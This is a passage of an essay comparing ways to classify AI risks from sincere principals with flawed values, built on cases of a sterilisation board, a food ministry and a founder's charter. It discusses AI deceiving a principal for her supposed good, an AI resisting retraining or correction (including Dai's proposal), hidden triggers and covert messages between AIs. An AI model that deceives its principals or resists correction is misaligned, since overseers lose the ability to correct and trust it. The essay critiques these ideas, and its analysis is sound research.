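The AI that hides a clause in the founder's charter also deceives its principal to bring about an outcome it thinks she would accept if she knew better. Many people will sympathise with it, because they think identical neighbourhoods are a bad idea and the power to amend a charter is a good one. But the two AIs may be equally confident, and both hide the evidence people would need to check them. To train an AI that deceives people only when it is right, the trainers would need some way to tell when it is right. If they had one, they could show it to the founder instead of having the AI deceive her.

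On the other hand, if they train an AI never to override anybody, the only protection for the patients in A and the later members in C is its willingness to decline. An open refusal avoids the worst of both approaches, since the founder knows the AI has refused and can argue or go elsewhere. But if she controls the AI's training, she can retrain it until it agrees. If the AI resisted the retraining so that it could keep refusing, it would be overriding her.

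### Corrigible by whom?

An AI that accepts retraining is corrigible in the strict sense, meaning it has no incentive to stop its operators from modifying it or shutting it down. That lets people fix its mistakes, but Dai claimed in 2018 that "in some ways corrigibility is actually opposed to safety", because the people correcting it may be unsafe themselves.

Christiano replied that an AI can be corrigible by whomever we choose, and that "humans in the real world" may not be the best choice. In C, the outcome depends almost entirely on this choice. If the AI is corrigible only by the founder, nobody can correct it after she dies. If it is corrigible by the current members, they can change the charter as soon as enough of them see the flaw, even if the AI never does. In A, an AI corrigible by the board will keep listing patients. One corrigible by parliament would have stopped in 1975 at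 the latest, but only one corrigible by the patients would have stopped in time to spare most of them.

Companies already have to make this choice. In another discussion that year, Christiano described an engineer at Google who trains an AI to be corrigible to a customer called Alice. Dai pointed out that the AI wouldn't give Alice its source code, help her hack into a bank, or let her modify it or shut it down. He suggested that "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" might be a better description. Christiano had acknowledged that such an AI would be only imperfectly corrigible to its users, because the engineers' own motives are imperfect. So a company with sound values can protect later members from the founder, but a company that shares her flaw will train the AI to share it too.

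An AI could also be corrigible by idealised humans, but Dai thought that one that understood how to do philosophy might be safer still.

### An AI that answers to idealised humans

In 2018, Dai made his own proposal for protecting an AI from the flaws of the people around it. The AI's final goal would be to satisfy the values that a group of idealised humans would settle on after reflection. These humans would be detailed computer simulations of human brains, living together in a safe and familiar virtual environment. Nobody could manipulate them, and they would meet new situations only when they were ready.

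Such a simulation would take far too much computing power, at least at first. So the designers would give the AI a hint that, for now, it can serve the final goal by learning from actual people. If those people later became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised humans would want.

One commenter said he would often trust people who are in a situation over idealised people who think about it from a distance. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. Dai answered that the idealised humans could choose to undergo it too, once they had worked out how to do so safely, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The idealised humans might still avoid a painful experience for their own sake,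 even if it would teach them something that matters to everyone else. They might also conclude that they are living in a simulation and behave differently.

Another commenter distrusted reflection itself and thought that gut feelings are the real safety check, because they can stop someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a class of people. Bennett's advice to keep one's sympathies sharp rests on a similar thought. Dai replied with a case in which gut feelings give little guidance: a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. It's unclear whether you may turn the game off, or whether saving it first helps if you never intend to resume it. Leaving it running could also be wrong, because you might be wasting resources that could do more good elsewhere.

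A more serious difficulty is that Dai's plan has the AI resist correction. Since actual people might become corrupt in ways the AI can't yet detect, he thought it should start protecting itself from them early on and resist any attempt to change its final goal. If its designers had described the idealised humans wrongly, the AI would also resist their attempts to correct the description. It would have the same justification as the AI in the city-planning example, that people would agree with it if they knew better.

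In C, the proposal might not remove the flaw. If the AI answers only to the founder's idealised self, her creed may survive any amount of reflection. A larger group of idealised humans would be more likely to include someone who objects, but the designers would have to decide who belongs to it, and nobody could revise their list once the AI was powerful enough.

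## Ways of classifying that do not start from intent

The founder passes every check because the people who designed the checks were looking for bad intentions. A company that sorted risks some other way might ask her different questions. Several writers have proposed alternatives, and four tests help to compare them.

1. The classification has a place for a sincere principal with flawed values.
2. Once someone has put a case in its place, they have a better idea of what to do about it.
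3. People can classify a case without first settling which values are right.
4. People can't easily turn the classification against opponents who merely disagree with them.

A classification cannot easily pass both test 1 and test 3. The principal's flawed values define the case, so nobody can apply a category for exactly that case without first deciding which values are flawed. To pass both tests, a classification must identify such cases by some other feature that both the principal and the critics can see.

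We can apply test 3 by asking whether a supporter and an opponent of the sterilisation board in 1935 would put its programme in the same category. For test 4, we can consider how the board would classify the doctor who alters records to keep her patients off its lists.

### Adding a category for flawed values

The simplest remedy is to add the missing category. jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) do this in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, dividing the ways AI could cause intense suffering on a large scale into human misuse, "uncontrolled misaligned AI" and "uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values". They think people who discuss AI safety have overlooked the last category entirely. Their examples include AI that expands factory farming, AI that neglects suffering because it is optimising something else, and AI that copies lives full of severe, chronic pain.

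The word "uncontrolled" excludes much of what the category seems meant for. The board in A and the food ministry in B both control their AIs. The ministry's farms would therefore count as misuse, and jonleighton and david-veldran do list "optimizing factory farming" there. If the ministry lost the ability to switch the AI off, the same farms would move to the category for flawed values. Only the founder's charter in C fits the category well, and it does so only after she dies.

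Dropping "uncontrolled" would allow all three cases to be included, but someone would still have to decide whose values are flawed. jonleighton and david-veldran see the flaw as a failure to prioritise the prevention of suffering. But the sterilisation board believed it was sparing children a life of misery. It lacked respect for a patient's refusal, and might have sterilised more people if it had given even more weight to suffering. The two writers list the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life as a danger under misaligned AI, but an AI perfectly aligned with someone who cared only about ending suffering could do the same thing.

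They also recommend assessing how AI systems affect suffering, which would be useful in B because an assessor could count broken legs among the hens without asking what the ministry intended. The ministry might publish the figures and carry on, but its critics would have them. They also recommend responsible human control over AI, which would help in C but not in B, where people are in control throughout.

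The category does badly on the last test. The board could say that the doctor who alters records has flawed values, with no evidence except that she disagrees with the board. An accusation of malice requires at least some evidence about what a person wants.

### People as systems that fail

In 2018 Dai called the problem "human safety problems". He argued that AI designers shouldn't assume people are safe, because many of the failures they worry about in AI probably have human counterparts. On this view, an AI and the people it serves form one system, and designers should expect either part to fail.

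Dai saw two broad remedies. Designers could strengthen the safety mechanisms people already have, such as moral reflection, or transfer power from people to AI systems designed from the start to be safer. One commenter hoped it would be easier to train the people who supervise AI until they no longer had these problems. Christiano replied that some people help train the AI, while others use it to get what they want. A company can choose and train the first group, but it can't replace its customers, including the founder, with highly trained supervisors.

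The comparison with engineering fits some sincere principals better than others. A government deciding whether digital minds may vote faces a situation that nobody's values developed to handle, but the sterilisation board faced a familiar one. Its members had dealt with asylums and poor relief for years, and their values gave steady, confident answers. An engineer who tested the board for erratic behaviour in strange conditions would probably have found it reliable.

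It is also unclear what counts as a failure. Another commenter asked Dai how someone's values could be misaligned with themselves, when an aligned AI is supposed to match those values. Dai answered that when people's judgements become random in strange situations, it seems wrong to treat the results as what they really value. This is a good answer for such people, but the founder's and Caligula's judgements are coherent, so calling either set of judgements broken requires a standard from outside that person's own values.

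The board could also use this classification against the doctor, by saying that the strain of meeting patients had damaged her judgement. That may be worse than saying her values are flawed, because people try to repair someone they think is malfunctioning, instead of arguing with them as they usually would with someone they think is wrong.

### Bob and the bargain

Others would drop the division instead of adding to it. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) starts from a simple version of the usual categories. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators didn't. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, and it happened through error.

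She then imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. He suspects that if purchases like this continue, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles even if the people involved believe climate change will be a catastrophe. The AI systems' only goal turns out to be that certain businesses nominally succeed, and they eventually devote all the universe's resources to a host of thriving twenty-first-century businesses.

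The outcome looks like misalignment because it satisfies the AI systems' strange values. It also looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which his own business did worse. For the manufacturers and legislators who left the decision to people like Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that it may not make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values. This one required both Bob and the AI, who struck a bargain that benefited them and harmed the rest of the world.

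Like the food ministry, Bob leaves out some of those who count, in his case people who will live centuries from now. His case differs because his AI has aims of its own, so it doesn't serve him faithfully. But her point about combined choices also applies when an AI serves faithfully. Suppose 1,000 patients meet the board's criteria and, as in the earlier invented example, doctors left to themselves would apply for 600 of them.

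- With the board's criteria and the AI, all 1,000 patients face an application.
- With the criteria but no AI, 600 do.
- With no criteria, none do.

The AI therefore makes a difference to 400 patients and the board to all 1,000. These figures add up to 1,400, more than the number of patients, because 400 of the applications needed both the board and the AI. So nobody can split the harm between the board's values and its AI.

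Grace doesn't offer new categories to replace the old ones. Her argument allows for any mixture of motives, assumes no particular ethical view, and gives the board no label for the doctor. Its weakness is that a company that accepts it still doesn't know whether to start with Bob, his AI or the law.

### Misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues that the difference between misuse and misalignment will matter less as AI systems become agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to pursue a harmful goal on its own. Its behaviour may then look much like that of an agent that chose such a goal for itself.

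He thinks the technical work overlaps for the same reason. Companies need similar tools to monitor users and to monitor AI systems. An AI may suddenly change its behaviour because it has been hiding its aims or because somebody has planted a secret trigger in it, so researchers could look for both problems in similar ways. Two AI systems that pass each other hidden messages pose much the same problem as a person who finds wording that gets round an AI's safeguards.

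In governance, he thinks the size of the actor often matters more than whether a human or an AI is to blame. For example, publishing powerful AI models looks dangerous if the main threat from biological weapons comes from terrorists, but it might help if the main threat comes from governments, because they will have the models anyway and other people could use them for defence.

Ngo therefore proposes looking for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that are trying to grab power illegitimately. A coalition might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He says outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

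A sincere principal may not need to grab power. The sterilisation board received its power from parliament, the food ministry runs a lawful department, and the first members of the founder's community joined freely. If "illegitimate" means illegal, none of them is a misaligned coalition. If it means unjust, perhaps no board can legitimately sterilise someone who refuses. But the board's supporters in 1935 would have disagreed, so the proposal would fail test 3.

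The overlap he identifies between technical measures doesn't help with these cases either. A system that monitors both users and AIs is still built to catch someone who is hiding something or evading control, and the board is doing neither.

The proposal could also protect a sincere principal from correction. When later members in C try to retrain the AI that enforces their charter, they are a group trying to take power in a way the charter forbids, so the founder's lawyers could call them a misaligned coalition without stretching the definition much. Ngo wants a scheme that addresses risks from large actors as well as small ones, which should make it harder for governments to use it only against their opponents, but those who already hold power usually have the most say in what counts as legitimate.

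### Sorting by how things turn out

Philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future often classify disasters by outcome. Nick Bostrom uses "flawed realisation" for a future in which humanity develops advanced technology but ends up with something far worse than it could have had. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord distinguishes permanent dystopias that almost nobody wants, those that a few people impose on the rest, and those that most people desire because they are mistaken about what is good. The desired dystopia is the closest of these categories to the case of a sincere principal with flawed values, and it would include a world that never recognises some serious injustice. An essay from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, shows why such categories are needed. It presents misaligned AI destroying humanity as less worrying than a world that survives and does terrible things,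 because extreme suffering can exist alongside great abundance.

The food ministry's policy would be a desired dystopia if it spread across the world and lasted, and if hens matter morally. The founder's charter is harder to place because it would change category over time, even with the same wording. The first members want it. If their grandchildren object and the AI overrules them, the dead founder is imposing it on them. If the AI then persuades the great-grandchildren that the creed is right, it becomes desired again.

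Bostrom and Ord were classifying threats to humanity's whole future, so Case A is too small and too brief for any of these categories. Sweden replaced its law after about forty years.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to remedies. A town that knows only that three people drowned in a pond can't tell whether to fence it, teach swimming or arrest somebody. Similarly, a flawed future could come from a tyrant, a misaligned AI or a well-meaning parliament, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

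People also can't call an outcome flawed without some idea of a better one. Asking the inhabitants wouldn't settle the matter, because Bostrom's category would include worlds whose inhabitants are delighted with them. The board could also use the category against its critics. Many eugenicists feared that society was degenerating, and they would have said the doctor was helping to bring about this kind of future.

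### Recording several features separately

A risk can be classified by several features instead of a single label. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and tried to record three causal features of each: whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the AI was deployed (released for use). The first feature has a third option for interactions between humans and AIs and for unclear cases.

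They define intent more broadly than most writers on misuse do. A risk is intentional if somebody pursuing a goal would expect the outcome, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Nobody has to want the outcome or think of it as harm. So the infertility of the board's patients is intentional, and so is the suffering of the ministry's hens if the officials foresee it, even though they would gladly avoid it at the same price. The founder's charter needs two entries, an intentional one for later members being unable to amend it, which she expects, and an unintentional one for the damage from a flaw she can't see.

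The board and its critics could agree on every one of these entries, which is an advantage over any category with "flawed" in its name. The disadvantage is that the board's entry would look the same as one for a sadist who sterilised people for fun.

Slattery and colleagues coded 35 per cent of risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. The remaining 30 per cent or so are a problem for anyone who chooses safeguards by intent, because it was unclear from the sources whether anybody would expect the harm. The results for cause were similar. The researchers attributed 42 per cent of risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and put 21 per cent in the remaining category.

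These percentages count entries in other people's lists, so they reflect what writers have worried about, not how often harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues also didn't record how likely or severe each risk is, and they haven't formally tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

Their repository has a second classification, by type of harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. One of the domains, "Malicious actors & misuse", still depends on intent. The board's programme could go under unfair discrimination, and the founder's charter perhaps under the centralisation of power. The food ministry has no obvious place, because none of the short descriptions of the subdomains mentions animals. One subdomain does cover the welfare of AI systems, though only 3 per cent of the frameworks discussed it.

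A classification based on what people already worry about will tend to omit the risks they overlook. One compiled from Swedish government reports in 1935 might have included the cost of poor relief and left out a patient's right to refuse surgery. Slattery and colleagues update their database, but new concerns can enter it only after somebody has written about them.

They suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI systems with technical standards. Training might help a careless official, but it probably wouldn't have helped the board, because the instructors would probably have used the same textbooks as the board.

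More columns might help. LaCroix argues that people should ask whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, and the answers to the last two questions could each have a column. In A, both sides would have to write that the AI serves the board and that patients lose their fertility. They would still disagree about whether the AI is aligned enough, but both would have written down what they were disagreeing about. In B, the two sides would first have to agree to list the hens.

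### Sorting by what would have prevented the harm

Another option is to choose which features to record by asking what would have prevented the harm. At least four protections seem relevant to sincere errors: moral inquiry, dissent, reversibility and shared power. Their effects would have differed across the three cases.

| Protection | A: sterilisation board | B: food ministry | C: founder's charter |
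|---|---|---|---|
| Moral inquiry: time and help to examine one's values | Might have changed some members' minds | Probably the best hope, if the hens matter | Has already failed for decades |
| Dissent: those affected can refuse or object, with effect | Would have stopped the coerced operations | Hens can't object, so someone would have to speak for them | Would help if members' objections could suspend a clause |
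| Reversibility: people can undo the decision later | Could end the policy but not restore fertility | Later officials could close the farms | Would let members repair the charter |
| Shared power: no one party decides alone | Would help if patients or reluctant doctors had a veto | Would help only if some of those who shared power cared about hens | Would let living members overrule the founder |

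The table separates cases that an intent-based classification would lump together. The patients in A most needed a right to refuse, the hens in B need somebody to think harder about them, and the members in C need a way to amend their charter. The table also groups cases that differ only in motive. A right to refuse protects a patient from a sadistic board as well as from a kind one, so nobody has to determine the board's motive.

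Christiano's 2018 reply to the commenter who wanted to train supervisors contains a similar idea, though he was listing remedies and not proposing a classification. He suggested using AI to help people clarify what they want, learning more about good deliberation and about what corrupts values, changing institutions, and giving more influence to very wise people. The last of these is in some tension with sharing power. People would have to agree on who is wise, and the board in A consisted of respected experts.

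Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, agrees with an encyclical's claim that alignment work is necessary but insufficient without public debate over which values AI is aligned to. In Sweden, more debate would have helped mainly if the people likely to be sterilised had taken part and had some power over the result.

It would be better to ask which protections are missing than what would have prevented the harm. Taken literally, the second question fails test 3, because the board would deny that there was any harm to prevent. But the board and its critics could agree, without having to say whose values are flawed, that the patients have no effective right to refuse, that surgeons can't reliably undo the operation, and that one body sets the criteria.

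The doctor who alters records also lacks some of these protections, since she acts alone and in secret, where nobody can object or overrule her. But the board can undo what she does by putting a patient back on its list next year, while a patient it has sterilized can't count on having her fertility restored. A rule that demanded extra scrutiny for irreversible acts would therefore apply more strongly to the board than to the doctor.

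Such a rule would also catch many good projects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 large projects using AI would do serious harm through somebody's flawed values. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 are both hard to reverse and imposed on people who can't refuse, and that these 200 include 40 of the harmful projects. Reviewers who examined the 200 would find a harmful project one time in five, compared with one in twenty if they chose at random, so a missing protection is a reason to look more closely. It is not a reason to refuse, because a company that banned all 200 would stop 160 harmless projects and still miss 10 harmful ones.

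The protections can also help the wrong side. Slave-owners objected to abolition, and a government that had given them a veto would have kept slavery. So someone still has to judge whose objections should count, though often only after the lack of a protection has drawn attention to the case.

### What the existing division was for

The usual division of AI risks can be defended on the grounds that Shah and colleagues at DeepMind drew it up to help a developer choose safeguards, and never claimed that it was complete. Fire extinguisher labels are limited in a similar way. They show which materials an extinguisher works on, because water spreads burning oil, but they don't cover arson, because a person facing a fire needs to know what is burning, not who lit it.

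Ngo would dispute how much the safeguards against malicious people differ from those against malicious machines. Even if he is right, his complaint is that the division is inefficient. A company that uses it will still protect itself against poisoners and deceptive AI.

This defence works well for a developer's technical plan, but less well when people treat the division as a complete list of what could go wrong. Ngo noticed that the speakers at the event where he gave his talk disagreed about whether there are three or four types of AI risk, but all accepted at least misuse and misalignment. Someone who learns only those two could easily assume that a well-meaning user with an obedient AI is safe.

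DeepMind groups cases by the safeguards they need, and sorting them by missing protections would extend that method. A poisoner's bad intent is a useful sign of which safeguards are needed. For sincere principals, a company could check directly whether the people affected can refuse and whether anyone can undo the result. It could use both classifications, since a poisoner may need neither permission nor a permanent charter to do harm.

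| Proposal | Has a place for the case? | Helps someone choose what to do? | Works without settling ethics? | Hard to turn against opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's four areas | No, except partly as a structural risk | Yes for malice and misalignment | Mostly, if people judge intent by the principal's own description | Fairly, since an accuser needs evidence of intent |
| AI aligned with flawed values | Yes, if "uncontrolled" is dropped | Partly, through assessments of suffering | No | No |
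| Human safety problems | Yes for unfamiliar situations, less clearly for familiar ones | Partly, through help with reflection | No for people with coherent values | No |
| No division | Yes, along with everything else | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned coalitions | No for lawful power | Yes for illegal grabs for power | Only if "illegitimate" means illegal | No |
| Outcomes | Yes for vast and lasting harm | Hardly | No | No |
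| Separate causal features | Yes, but without marking it out | A little | Mostly | Mostly |
| Missing protections | Yes for A and C, less surely for B | Yes | Mostly, though people must agree on who is affected | Partly |
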